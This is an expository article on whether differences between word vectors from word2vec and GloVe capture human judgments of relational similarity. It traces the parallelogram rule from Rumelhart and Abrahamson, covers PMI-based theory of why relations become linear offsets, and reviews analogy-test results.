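# Word-vector distances as a measure of human relational similarity

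## Relations as differences between word vectors

Relational similarity is the degree to which the relation between one pair of words resembles the relation between another pair. *Kitten* relates to *cat* as *chick* relates to *chicken*, but *hen* relates to *rooster* differently. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe assign each word a list of numbers, called a word vector, which they compute from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Subtracting the vector for *kitten* from the vector for *cat* gives a difference vector, which researchers have used to represent the relation between the two words. The distance between two difference vectors can then be compared with people's judgments of how similar the two relations are.

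How closely differences between word vectors match human ratings of relational similarity depends on the relation and the task. The vectors differ in nearly the same direction from farmer to tractor as from soldier to gun, and for relations like this the match is good. Synonym pairs show little sign of a shared direction, and for them there is no match. People completing an analogy can often succeed by choosing a word close in meaning to the third word, but people rating two complete pairs have to compare the relations themselves.

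### The parallelogram rule

The idea that a relation is a displacement in space is much older than word2vec. It goes back to *A Model for Analogical Reasoning* (Rumelhart and Abrahamson, 1973), which tested it on the names of animals. The space came from Nancy Henley, who in 1969 had asked people to rate every pair of 30 common mammals for dissimilarity, from 0 (identical) to 10. Henley used multidimensional scaling to arrange the mammals as points whose distances matched the ratings as closely as possible. Three dimensions, roughly size, ferocity and humanness, gave a reasonable fit.

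On such a map, judging how similar two animals are means reading off how far apart they lie. Rumelhart and Abrahamson argued that judging an analogy is the same kind of act, except that direction counts as well as distance. Whoever asserts that A is to B as C is to D asserts that the step from A to B is the step from C to D. In vectors, B − A = D − C, so the ideal fourth term lies at

D = B − A + C

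and the four points form a parallelogram. A person who has to choose among several answers should then favour the one nearest the ideal point, with the odds of choosing any other falling off with its distance.

Kinship terms illustrate the rule. Son, daughter, father, mother, nephew, niece, uncle and aunt can be placed at the eight corners of a cube whose three dimensions correspond to sex, generation, and direct or collateral descent. The step from son to daughter runs along one edge, and the same step from uncle leads to aunt. Rumelhart and Abrahamson chose these coordinates by hand, so the example shows only how the rule works. Their evidence for the rule came from tests with mammal names.

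In their first experiment 35 students ranked four possible answers to each of 30 problems such as rat:pig::goat:?, and the experimenters picked the answers at graded distances from the ideal point. The nearest answer took 70.9% of first choices, against the 25% that guessing would give it, and the farthest took under 5%. (For the goat, the students preferred cow, then sheep, then rabbit, then chimpanzee.)

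The second experiment was a harder test. If only the ideal point matters, two different analogies that lead to the same point, such as gorilla:deer::bear:? and beaver:sheep::dog:?, should draw the same answers. In the experiment, 44 students worked through twelve such pairs. Most pairs fit the rule, but the total disagreement was larger than chance would produce (chi-squared of 109.7 on 60 degrees of freedom). Rumelhart and Abrahamson found the result more tolerable with the two worst comparisons dropped (84.0 on 54), though chance alone would still exceed that value less than once in a hundred tries. They concluded that the rule holds "at least to a first order of approximation", which seems about right.

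In the third experiment, twenty-five students learned three invented animals, the bof, the dax and the zuk, purely from analogies such as "sheep is to cat as bof is to bear". They then rated how different each was from the real mammals, and their ratings correlated at .95, .90 and .92 with the distances on Henley's map. So people could use the rule's output as a new concept, at least in this small domain.

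The domain was very favourable because all 30 words name things of one class that differ by degrees on the same few attributes. Rumelhart and Abrahamson knew this, and asked where on the map the word *animal* would go. They thought that relations between a class and its members needed a richer representation than points in space, and were already working on a network model of meaning to supply one.

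Few psychologists took up the parallelogram rule afterwards. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, in *Parallelograms revisited*, mention only a handful of applications and one rival, a cruder "nearest neighbour" rule. In 1993 Sadler and Shoben found that this rule predicted people's choices better when the words named occupations. Under it, a person checks whether B or C is closer to A, then answers with something close to C if B is closer, or something close to B if C is closer.

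### Vectors from text

Scaling is also impractical for large vocabularies because people have to rate every pair of words. Thirty mammals make 435 pairs, and 10,000 words would make about 50 million. To apply the rule to a whole language, researchers usually get the positions from text instead, on the principle that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. Earlier methods such as latent semantic analysis counted how often each word occurred in each document and compressed the resulting table. Word2vec and GloVe use a narrower context, a window of a few words on either side.

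Two training methods make up word2vec, both due to Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. One predicts a word from its neighbours. The other, skip-gram, predicts the neighbours from the word, and it is the version that matters most here. It starts with arbitrary vectors and adjusts them to

maximise (1/T) Σ Σ log p( w(t+j) | w(t) )

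where T is the number of words in the text, the outer sum runs over every position t, and the inner sum runs over the neighbours at positions up to c places before or after t. The probability p is high when the vector for the word w(t) has a large dot product with a second, separate "context" vector for the neighbour. (The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results.)

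To convert dot products into probabilities, the program would have to go through the entire vocabulary, perhaps millions of words, at every step. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced this with negative sampling, which needs less computation. The program learns to tell a word's actual neighbour apart from a few words drawn at random, and two to five random words are enough for a very large text. Each adjustment moves a word's vector toward the context vectors of its true neighbours and away from those of the random words. Words that appear near the same neighbours therefore receive similar adjustments and end up close together. Methods like this made it possible to train on more than 100 billion words in a day on a single machine.

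GloVe reaches a similar result from the other end. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, first count, over the whole text, how often each word occurs near each other word, and then fit vectors to the counts. For every pair of words with count X, the program adjusts the vectors to

minimise Σ f(X) · ( w · w̃ + b + b̃ − log X )²

Here w is the vector of one word, w̃ is the context vector of the other, b and b̃ are single numbers that account for how common each word is, and f is a weight. The weight is zero for pairs that never occur together, rises with the count, and stays at 1 for counts of 100 or more. This keeps rare, accidental pairings and very frequent words like *the* from dominating the fit.

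Neither procedure is trained on relations, so the program never receives an analogy, a list of capitals or a label such as "opposite". Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues stress this about their plot of countries and capitals, in which the lines from country to capital run roughly parallel even though the training included no supervised information about what a capital is.

GloVe needs a small qualification, because Pennington and colleagues designed it with vector differences in mind. They noticed that the difference between *ice* and *steam* shows up in the ratios of how likely other words are to occur near each. *Solid* is 8.9 times as likely to occur near *ice* as near *steam*, *gas* is about a twelfth as likely, and *water* and *fashion*, which apply to both or to neither, give ratios near 1. They then chose the form of the model so that the difference between two word vectors would reflect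 such ratios. GloVe's training data still contains no relations, and why a relation should come out as a constant offset is a question for theory.

### The revival of 2013

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) reintroduced the parallelogram rule in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, a few months before word2vec. They apparently rediscovered it independently, as they do not cite Rumelhart and Abrahamson. They examined the word vectors inside a recurrent neural network language model, which processes text one word at a time and predicts the next, after training it on 320 million words of broadcast news. The difference between the vectors for *apple* and *apples* was nearly the same as the difference between those for *car* and *cars*, and similar regularities held for gender and other relations of meaning.

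Their vector offset method answers A:B::C:? by scaling all vectors to length one, computing B − A + C, and returning the word whose vector makes the smallest angle with the result. The word2vec papers then made the method famous with two examples: *king* − *man* + *woman* is nearest to *queen*, and *Madrid* − *Spain* + *France* is nearest to *Paris*.

Mikolov and his co-workers used the 1973 formula but applied it differently. The students in San Diego chose among four animals, whereas the program searches its whole vocabulary, which has three million entries in the widely used word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Rumelhart and Abrahamson measured straight-line distance from the ideal point, whereas Mikolov and his co-workers measured angle. The word2vec version also leaves the three words of the question out of the search, so it cannot return *king* or *woman* as its answer.

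Peterson and colleagues point out that in both versions the space came from information about single words. Henley's raters compared animals with animals, while word2vec and GloVe fit words to their contexts. Nobody adjusted the positions to make them capture relations. Any two points in a space have a vector between them, so any two words in any such space have a "relation" in this sense. Whether that vector corresponds to a relation people recognise is an empirical question, and applying the rule to the vocabulary of an entire language tests it far more severely than applying it to 30 mammals.

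### Two measures of relational similarity

Completing an analogy is one use of the rule. The other use is to take two complete pairs and compute how alike their relations are, and for that one needs a way of comparing difference vectors. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, compared human ratings with two. For difference vectors r1 and r2, cosine similarity is

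(r1 · r2) / ( |r1| × |r2| )

that is, the dot product divided by the two lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The Euclidean measure is

1 − |r1 − r2|

or one minus the straight-line distance between the tips of the two vectors when both start from the same point. It falls whenever the vectors differ in direction or in length.

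The two can disagree about which relations are most alike. Suppose three word pairs have the difference vectors r1 = (2, 1), r2 = (4, 2) and r3 = (1, 2). (The real ones in these studies have 300 entries.)

- By cosine, r1 and r2 have a dot product of 10 and lengths whose product is 10, so their similarity is 1.0. For r1 and r3 it is 4 divided by 5, or 0.8. The pair closest to the first is the second.
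- By straight-line distance, r1 lies 2.24 from r2 and only 1.41 from r3. The Euclidean measure comes to −1.24 and −0.41. The pair closest to the first is now the third.

The second pair's difference vector points in the same direction as the first's but is twice as long. Cosine similarity treats the two relations as the same. The original rule does not, because Rumelhart and Abrahamson required A to resemble B in the same way and "to exactly the same degree" as C resembles D. Chen and colleagues therefore regard the Euclidean measure as more faithful to the 1973 model, although cosine is the usual choice for word2vec and GloVe. The negative values don't matter here because Chen and colleagues correlated the measure with people's ratings, and subtracting a constant from every value leaves a correlation unchanged.

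These measures are easily confused with the distance between two word vectors, which indicates how similar the words are. The vector for *dog* should be closer to the vector for *cat* than to the vector for *tree*, but these distances don't show whether dog:cat shares a relation with some other pair. Testing that requires computing the difference between the vectors in each pair and then comparing the two differences. The words in one pair need not be close to those in the other. *Car* and *novel* have little to do with each other, but car:engine and novel:epilogue are both cases of a whole and its part, so a measure of relational similarity should score the two pairs as alike however far apart the vectors for *car* and *novel* are.

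The vector offset method somewhat mixes the distance between words with the distance between relations. When the fourth word was already given and the task was to rate the analogy, Mikolov and colleagues, working with the recurrent-network vectors, took the cosine between B − A + C and D. Suppose C lies at (10, 0), the step from A to B is (0, 1), and D lies at (10, −1). Then B − A + C is (10, 1), and its cosine with D is 0.98, nearly perfect. But the step from C to D is (0, −1), the opposite of the step from A to B, so the cosine between the two difference vectors is −1. D scored well only because it lies near C. Since word similarity can produce a high offset score in this way, comparing difference vectors measures relations more cleanly.

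### A taxonomy of relations and the SemEval norms

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues published a large set of analogy questions along with word2vec, but it covers a narrow range of meanings. Nine of its fourteen categories concern grammar, such as *walking* to *walked*. The other five are capitals of common countries, capitals of all countries, currencies, cities within states, and male and female terms, and all but the last concern geography. Testing whether difference vectors match human judgment across relations in general requires a broader set of relations.

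Four-term analogies were a staple of American entrance examinations, and psychologists who worked on testing had already classified the semantic relations that such questions can involve. The taxonomy in Bejar, Chaffin and Embretson's *Cognitive and Psychometric Analysis of Analogical Problem Solving* (1991) has ten broad relation types, each with several finer subtypes. For example, the subtypes of PART-WHOLE include object and component (car:engine) and collection and member (forest:tree).

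The table gives one subtype for each type, with an example that Chen and colleagues use.

| Relation type | Subtype | Example | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLASS-INCLUSION | Taxonomic | flower:tulip | a tulip is a kind of flower |
| PART-WHOLE | Object:Component | car:engine | an engine is part of a car |
| SIMILAR | Synonymy | car:auto | the words mean the same |
| CONTRAST | Contrary | old:young | the words are opposites |
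| ATTRIBUTE | Item:Attribute | beggar:poor | a beggar is poor |
| NON-ATTRIBUTE | Item:Nonattribute | fire:cold | a fire is not cold |
| CASE RELATIONS | Agent:Instrument | soldier:gun | a soldier uses a gun |
| CAUSE-PURPOSE | Cause:Effect | joke:laughter | a joke causes laughter |
| SPACE-TIME | Location:Item | library:book | a library is where books are |
| REFERENCE | Sign:Significant | siren:danger | a siren signals danger |

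The order of the words matters. Tulip:flower is not an instance of the first relation, because the class has to come before its member. Swapping the words also reverses the direction of the difference vector.

In 2012 David Jurgens, Saif Mohammad, Peter Turney and Keith Holyoak turned the taxonomy into data for SemEval, a recurring competition in which research groups run their programs on a common language task. They used 79 subtypes. First they showed people three or four model examples of a subtype, such as car:engine, face:nose and novel:epilogue, and asked for more pairs with the same relation. This produced 3,218 different pairs, about 41 per subtype. Then a second group of people picked the best and worst examples of the relation from sets of these pairs. A pair's score depends on how often people chose it as best and how often as worst.

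Competing programs had to reproduce the resulting order within each subtype, with 10 subtypes for training and 69 for testing. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig tried the vector offset method on this task, scoring each pair by its average fit to the model examples. This in effect treats people's scores as measurements of relational similarity to those examples.

Chen and colleagues object to that reading, arguing that the scores measure typicality, which also depends on factors such as how readily a word comes to mind. They add that the instructions steered people toward the relation in general, so a score may have little to do with the particular pairs given as examples. Another object and its part could have replaced *car:engine* without much effect on how people ranked the other pairs, but the replacement would change the difference vector against which a program measures them. The norms also contain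 no judgments of how similar the relations in two specific pairs are, which is what a distance between difference vectors has to match. Chen and colleagues therefore took word pairs from the norms and collected new ratings of relational similarity for them.

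## Theory: when a relation becomes a constant offset

Any regularity in word2vec's difference vectors has to come from how often words occur near one another. In the ideal case, a short, exact condition on these counts makes the offset from *man* to *woman* equal the offset from *king* to *queen*. Real word vectors depart from this ideal in several ways, which probably does more harm when researchers compare two relations than when they complete an analogy.

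### From counts to dot products

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would produce. For a word w and a context word c,

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / ( P(w) × P(c) ) ]

Here P(w, c) is the share of all word-context pairs in the text that consist of w and c, and P(w) and P(c) are the shares that contain each word. If the two words occurred independently, the ratio would be 1 and the PMI 0. *Canada* and *snow* should have a positive PMI, and *Canada* and *desert* a negative one.

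In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that skip-gram with negative sampling amounts to compressing a table of PMI values, although nobody had designed it to do that. Their derivation looks at one word and one context word at a time. During training the program meets the two as true neighbours some number of times. It also meets them as a random pairing some number of times, which depends on how common both words are and on k, the number of random words drawn for each true neighbour. Training goes best when the odds that the program assigns to "true neighbour" equal the ratio of these two counts. If the pair comes up 40 times as true and 10 times as random, the best odds are 4 to 1. The program computes the odds as e raised to the dot product of the two vectors, so the best dot product is log 4, and in general

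w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

The shift by log k is the same in every cell of the table, so it disappears when one row is subtracted from another.

This holds exactly only if the vectors are long enough for every dot product to take its own best value. Levy and Goldberg trained on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words, which makes a table of about 36 billion cells, and vectors of a few hundred numbers can't reproduce all of them. Training then prioritizes frequent pairs, because errors on those worsen the training objective more. With vectors of 1,000 numbers, the objective was still 6% to 7% worse than the theoretical best, and with 100 numbers and five random words it was 39% worse.

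### The condition for equal differences

A small invented table shows how a relation can become a difference. The logarithms are to base 2, so 1 means the words occur together twice as often as expected by chance, 2 means four times as often, and −1 means half as often.

| | royal | male | female |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| queen | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| man | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| woman | 0 | −1 | 1 |

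Subtracting *king* from *queen* gives (0, −2, 2), and so does subtracting *man* from *woman*. The royal column cancels within the first pair because kings and queens are equally royal. The parallelogram rule therefore holds exactly for these rows, and *king* − *man* + *woman* gives (2, −1, 1), the row for *queen*.

A difference of 2 in base-2 logarithms is a factor of 4. So *queen* occurs near *female* four times as readily as *king* does, and *woman* does so four times as readily as *man*. For a:b and x:y to have equal differences, this has to hold in every column:

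P(c | b) / P(c | a) = P(c | y) / P(c | x) for every context word c

where P(c | a) is the probability that a word near a is c. The two words of each pair must differ by the same factor in their co-occurrence with every context. The factor may vary between contexts (here it is 4 for *female*, a quarter for *male* and 1 for *royal*), but both pairs must share it.

Pennington and colleagues built GloVe around ratios of this kind and supposed that they explained the analogies. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) proved this for word2vec, assuming that the vectors reproduce the PMI table exactly. If the ratios match, the two difference vectors have the same dot product with every context vector, so subtracting one from the other gives a vector whose dot product with every context vector is zero. If the context vectors span the space, only the zero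 vector has this property, so the two difference vectors are equal. Conversely, equal difference vectors imply equal ratios.

A single odd context is enough to break the condition. *Queen* also occurs near *bee*, so suppose the table has a fourth column for *bee*, with 2 for *queen* and 0 for the other three words. The differences become (0, −2, 2, 2) and (0, −2, 2, 0), and their cosine drops from 1 to 0.82, though nothing about gender has changed. Ethayarajh and colleagues make the same point with *open*:*closed* and *high*:*low*, which look like a good analogy. All four words have several senses, and the counts mix them, so the vectors are unlikely to form a parallelogram.

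Their main theorem restates the condition in terms of the four words alone. A parallelogram has opposite sides of equal length, and its corners lie in one plane. They showed that, under certain assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors falls in a straight line as the following quantity rises:

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log P(x, y)

(The "cs" stands for co-occurrence shifted.) We can thus calculate the side lengths from the counts. The analogy a:b::x:y holds exactly if and only if csPMI(a, b) equals csPMI(x, y), csPMI(a, x) equals csPMI(b, y), and the four words' rows in the table lie in one plane.

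The theorem needs four assumptions:

- The vectors reproduce the table without error.
- The word vectors and the context vectors each fill the whole space.
- Every word occurs near itself at the same rate, relative to its frequency.
- Each word's context vector is a scaled copy of its word vector.

Exact reproduction never happens in practice. The assumption about words occurring near themselves has moderate support. On Wikipedia, a word's frequency correlated at .825 with how often it appears in its own context. The theory also predicts a link between distance and csPMI, but their correlation was only about .50, which leaves three quarters of the variation in distance unexplained.

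Ethayarajh and colleagues then used the analogy questions that Mikolov and colleagues had published with word2vec. If the word pairs in a category form good parallelograms, they should all have about the same csPMI, so a category whose csPMI varies widely should have low accuracy. These are six of the fourteen categories.

| Category | Variance of csPMI | Median count of the pair together | Accuracy |
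|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of common countries | 0.35 | 3,436.5 | 95.4% |
| Past tense | 1.02 | 444 | 65.1% |
| Comparatives | 1.16 | 194.5 | 87.2% |
| Family terms | 2.90 | 1,855 | 83.6% |
| Opposites | 3.00 | 49 | 55.4% |
| Currencies | 4.01 | 19 | 9.2% |

Across all fourteen relations, variance and accuracy correlated at −.70. This supports the theorem only loosely, since family terms did much better than past tenses despite having almost three times the variance. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the failure on currencies mainly to rarity. A country and its currency occur together so rarely that chance variation in the text changes their csPMI, and word2vec also fits rare pairs less accurately.

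Other papers explain the parallelogram differently. *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015), by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, derives the link between PMI and dot products even for vectors with few dimensions. It assumes that a slowly changing topic generates the text and that word vectors spread evenly in all directions, which real ones generally don't. In *Analogies Explained* (2019), Allen and Hospedales start from paraphrase, asking when a set of words predicts the surrounding words as a single word would, and treat "a is to b" as a transformation of one word into another.

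### Words as lists of attributes

The ratio condition does not explain why any set of word pairs in a language should meet it, or how long the vectors must be. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) answer both questions in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* with a simplified model of language. Each word is a list of d yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or royal, so the words sit at the corners of a cube in d dimensions, much as Rumelhart and Abrahamson had placed the kinship terms. Each attribute independently affects which other words a word occurs with. In the simplest version, agreeing on attribute k multiplies how often two words occur together, relative to chance, by 1 + s, and disagreeing multiplies it by 1 − s. The strength s lies between 0 and 1 and varies from attribute to attribute. The ratio for a pair of words is the product of the factors for all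 the attributes.

In this model the ratio condition holds by construction. *King* and *queen* differ only in gender, as do *man* and *woman*. For any third word, the factors for all the other attributes cancel in each ratio, and only the factor for gender remains.

To find the word vectors, Korchinski and colleagues break the table of ratios into components. Each component gives every word one score, and the components are ordered by how much of the table they account for. A word's K-entry vector holds its scores on the first K components. For example, a language with four words and two attributes, with strengths of 0.36 for royalty and 0.25 for gender, has the following components.

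| | constant | royalty | gender | royalty × gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| woman | 1 | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| king | 1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| queen | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

With two components, the vectors encode only royalty, and *king* and *queen* are the same point. With three, the step from *man* to *woman* is (0, 0, 1), and so is the step from *king* to *queen*. With four, the steps become (0, 0, 1, −0.6) and (0, 0, 1, 0.6), and their cosine falls from 1 to 0.47. The fourth component encodes a combination of attributes, so changing a word's gender shifts it in opposite directions for royals and commoners. In this case, adding the fourth component makes the vectors describe the table more accurately but the relation less accurately.

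Taking logarithms removes the problem, because the ratio for a pair of words is a product of one factor per attribute, and its logarithm is therefore a sum of one term per attribute. Combinations of attributes add no components, so the table of PMI values has at most d + 1, each a simple function of a single attribute. Flipping one attribute then moves every word by exactly the same vector, whatever the strengths are. This is a good reason to expect offsets from word2vec and GloVe, since both fit something close to the logarithm of the counts.

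Korchinski and colleagues simulated a language of 8 attributes and 256 words. Vectors from the PMI table completed every analogy correctly once they had 8 or more entries. With the raw ratios and attributes of widely varying strengths, components for combinations of attributes appeared before those for some single attributes, and accuracy fell again in longer vectors. Random noise in the PMI table had a similar but milder effect. The leading components survived it, but beyond a certain length each further entry added mostly noise. Analogies break down at a length of the order of 2^(d/2) divided by the size of the noise, where d is the number of attributes. The model also works without a word for every combination of attributes. In a version with 12 attributes, accuracy remained excellent after the removal of 85% of the words, which discards more than 97% of the table.

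They also built vectors directly from Wikipedia's co-occurrence counts for 10,000 words and tested them on the questions of Mikolov and colleagues. As in the model, accuracy rose within the first components, and was higher with the logarithm of the ratios than with the raw ratios. Accuracy hardly dropped when they deleted from the table all direct co-occurrences between the two words of each pair in a category, such as *king* with *queen* and *man* with *woman*. In the model, this is because these cells are a tiny part of the table, and the positions of *king* and *queen* depend on how each co-occurs with thousands of other words.

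That result is hard to reconcile with Ethayarajh and colleagues' account of currencies. If deleting a pair's joint occurrences does little damage, having few of them is unlikely to be the main reason for a score of 9.2%. It seems more likely that currency names are themselves rare or ambiguous (a *pound* is also a weight), or that they don't differ from country names in a consistent way across other contexts.

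The Wikipedia test is limited evidence for the model. Accuracy on analogy questions shows that parallelograms exist, but not that independent attributes produced them. Most of the questions concern grammar and geography, where a clean attribute such as "plural" is easy to imagine. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out hierarchical attributes and words with several senses.

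### Noise that analogy tests forgive

Word2vec doesn't compress the PMI table in the most obvious way. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved a close approximation of its training procedure exactly and found that it learns the leading components, one after another, of a slightly different table:

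M* = ( P(i, j) − P(i)P(j) ) / ½( P(i, j) + P(i)P(j) )

When two words occur together about as often as chance predicts, their entry in M* nearly equals their PMI. But entries in M* never go below −2, whereas the PMI of two words that never occur together is minus infinity, and a compression of the PMI table uses most of its capacity on such pairs. With 200-dimensional vectors trained on two billion words of Wikipedia, word2vec answered 68.0% of the analogy questions correctly. Compressing M* gave 66.3%, and compressing the PMI table gave 8.4%.

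Karkada and colleagues then examined how the difference vectors scatter within sets of about 30 pairs, such as verbs in two forms. Each set looked like one shared direction plus random variation. As the vectors grew longer, the shared direction became clearer relative to the noise, then less clear. Categories with a clearer shared direction had higher accuracy.

However, accuracy on analogy questions did not always fall when the noise grew. Words also lie further apart in longer vectors, so *Tokyo* can still be the nearest word to *Japan* + *Paris* − *France* even though the predicted point is further from *Tokyo* than before. Excluding the three question words from the possible answers also helps.

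A direct comparison of two difference vectors lacks this advantage. Suppose each vector consists of a shared part of length 1 and a random part of length r, unrelated to the random part of the other. The cosine between them is about 1 / (1 + r²). If the random part is as long as the shared part, the cosine is 0.5, and if it is twice as long, the cosine is 0.2. So a relation can give accurate completions even when the difference vectors of any two of its pairs are only loosely similar.

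### Attributes that vary by degree

Gender is a binary attribute in the model, but the time of year is not. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) showed in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months occur together on Wikipedia depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar, and proved that the vectors for the months must then lie on a closed loop. In the two leading components the loop is a circle. The circle remained when they deleted all co-occurrences between months, because words such as *ski* and *beach* also vary with the season and still determine where the months lie. Historical years form an open curve for the same reason, and places on a map form a curved sheet.

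If the months lie on a circle, the relation "next month" has no constant offset. The steps from January to February and from July to August have equal lengths but point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1. The step from April to May is at right angles to both. The further components weaken this effect somewhat, but cosine similarity should still do badly on "next month", even though the relation is as clear as any.

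Hierarchies complicate this further. Nava and Wyart (2026) predict in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* that the leading components separate broad branches first, such as animals from plants, and finer ones later, and confirm this in word2vec.

### What follows for human judgments

Under this theory, difference vectors should agree well with human judgments when moving from the first word to the second changes the neighbouring words in the same way for every pair with the relation. This is roughly true of plural nouns and feminine titles. Agreement should be poor when people see a common relation but the neighbouring words change differently from pair to pair. For example, *car*:*engine* and *novel*:*epilogue* share a relation, but moving from *car* to *engine* probably raises the share of neighbours such as *cylinder*, while moving from *novel*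 to *epilogue* does not. Since the ratios differ, the difference vectors should differ too.

Difference vectors can also agree for a reason that has little to do with the relation. In *farmer*:*tractor* and *soldier*:*gun*, the two words in each pair share a topic, so subtracting their vectors largely cancels the topic and leaves mostly a shift from contexts typical of people to contexts typical of equipment. Much of that shift would probably also appear in *farmer*:*wheat*, although a farmer grows wheat and doesn't use it as a tool. Deleting the joint occurrences of two words barely changes their vectors, so sentences about farmers driving tractors may contribute very little to the difference vector.

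These theories explain why some patterns of counts produce particular arrangements of points, but they don't model how people compare relations. They also assume that some relations match attributes of single words. Korchinski and colleagues take their attributes from psychology but test them on text. A close match with human ratings would therefore be equally consistent with people subtracting points in a space and with people judging in some other way while noticing the same attributes that shape the text. A poor match would also be hard to interpret, because noise, ambiguous words or short vectors could spoil the measure even if the parallelogram rule correctly described how people judge.

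## Analogy tests with one correct answer

Most published scores for word-vector arithmetic come from analogy tests in which a program must name the missing fourth word and only one answer counts as correct. Accuracy depends heavily on whether the answer's vector is already close to the third word's, so these tests are a weak guide to whether difference vectors match the relations people see.

### The Google set

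The best-known test is the Google set, a collection of questions that Mikolov and colleagues published with word2vec. They wrote lists of word pairs by hand for five semantic and nine syntactic relations, then joined pairs from the same list into questions. Their list of 68 large American cities and their states, for example, yielded about 2,500 questions such as Chicago:Illinois::Stockton:?. The set has 8,869 semantic and 10,675 syntactic questions. It contains only single words, so *New York* is missing.

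To answer A:B::C:? with the vector offset method, a program ranks every word in the vocabulary by its cosine similarity to B − A + C, removes A, B and C, and returns the highest-ranked word left.

An answer is correct only if it exactly matches the word in the answer key. Synonyms count as mistakes, which is one reason Mikolov and colleagues thought 100% accuracy was probably unattainable. Guessing would score close to zero.

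Accuracy with vectors from the older recurrent network was 9% on the semantic questions and 36% on the syntactic ones. Skip-gram vectors trained on the same text raised this to 55% and 59%, and longer vectors trained on six billion words of news raised it to about 66% and 65%. Averaging the difference vectors of ten example pairs, instead of using one, added about 10 percentage points. This fits the theory that each difference vector is a shared direction plus noise specific to the pair.

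The overall percentage gives more weight to relations with more questions, and the two capital-city categories supply 5,030 of the 8,869 semantic questions. In Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, GloVe answered 79.6% of all the questions correctly but averaged only 67.8% across the 14 relations.

### Three word similarities in disguise

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, rewrote the scoring rule in a way that makes it less mysterious. When all vectors have length one, the cosine between a candidate D and the point B − A + C is

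(D · B − D · A + D · C) / |B − A + C|

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect which one wins. The program therefore picks the word with the largest value of

cos(D, C) − cos(D, A) + cos(D, B)

The formula selects a word D that is similar to C and B and unlike A. It only adds and subtracts similarities between single words, and never compares the step from C to D with the step from A to B.

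When an analogy is solved by adding and subtracting three similarities, one large similarity can outweigh the other two. For London:England::Baghdad:?, Levy and Goldberg's word2vec vectors gave *Mosul*, a city, instead of *Iraq*. *Iraq* was slightly closer than *Mosul* to *England* (0.153 against 0.130) and slightly further from *London* (0.130 against 0.141), as the analogy requires, but *Mosul* was much closer to *Baghdad* (0.755 against 0.631). Multiplying and dividing the similarities instead reduces this effect. It gave the right answer here and raised accuracy on the Google set from 62.7% to 66.7%.

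Levy and Goldberg also tried choosing D by the cosine between D − C and B − A, which is the cosine measure of relational similarity. It scored 14.5% on the Google set. They attribute this score to the many words that lie in roughly the right direction from C, at widely varying distances. For man:woman::king:?, the method is likely to pick a feminine word, but not necessarily a royal one.

On the SemEval relation norms, where the program only ranks pairs that people have already supplied, the same measure did better than the offset rule (44.8% against 38.5%). So a method can do badly at finding a word in a whole vocabulary but still be better at comparing two complete pairs, which is what human ratings of relational similarity involve.

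### Synonyms, opposites and categories

The Google set has almost no questions about dictionary and thesaurus relations, such as synonyms, antonyms and category names. (Its "opposites" are pairs that differ by a prefix, like *ethical* and *unethical*.) Köper, Scheible and Schulte im Walde (2015), in *Multilingual Reliability and "Semantic" Structure of Continuous Word Spaces*, built questions to fill this gap. They asked ten online workers for synonyms, antonyms and category names of each target word, kept the pairs that at least four of the ten had given, and combined them into analogies. They then tested one set of English word2vec vectors on both the Google questions and the new ones, using Levy and Goldberg's multiplying rule.

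| Relation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Comparatives | 95.4% |
| Capitals of common countries | 94.0% |
| Plural nouns | 92.4% |
| Family terms | 83.3% |
| Currencies | 19.5% |
| Antonyms (adjectives) | 11.6% |
| Synonyms (nouns) | 4.3% |
| Antonyms (verbs) | 1.3% |
| Category names (nouns) | 0.8% |
| Antonyms (nouns) | 0.4% |

The same vectors scored 96.2% on multiple-choice synonym questions from the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, where the program picks the closest of four words. They therefore do place synonyms near each other. But a word has many near neighbours, and the vector difference between *rumor* and *gossip* does little to identify the right one for *skyline*. When the program had to supply an antonym or a category, its wrong answers were most often synonyms. For example, given the pair manual:automatic and the word *unknown*, it returned *undetermined* instead of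 an antonym.

Some of the questions, such as screech:whisper::ink:erase, are strange enough that people get them wrong too. Counting a question as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in the top ten raised accuracy to 29.1% for noun synonyms and 25.5% for adjective antonyms, but only to 7.9% for noun categories.

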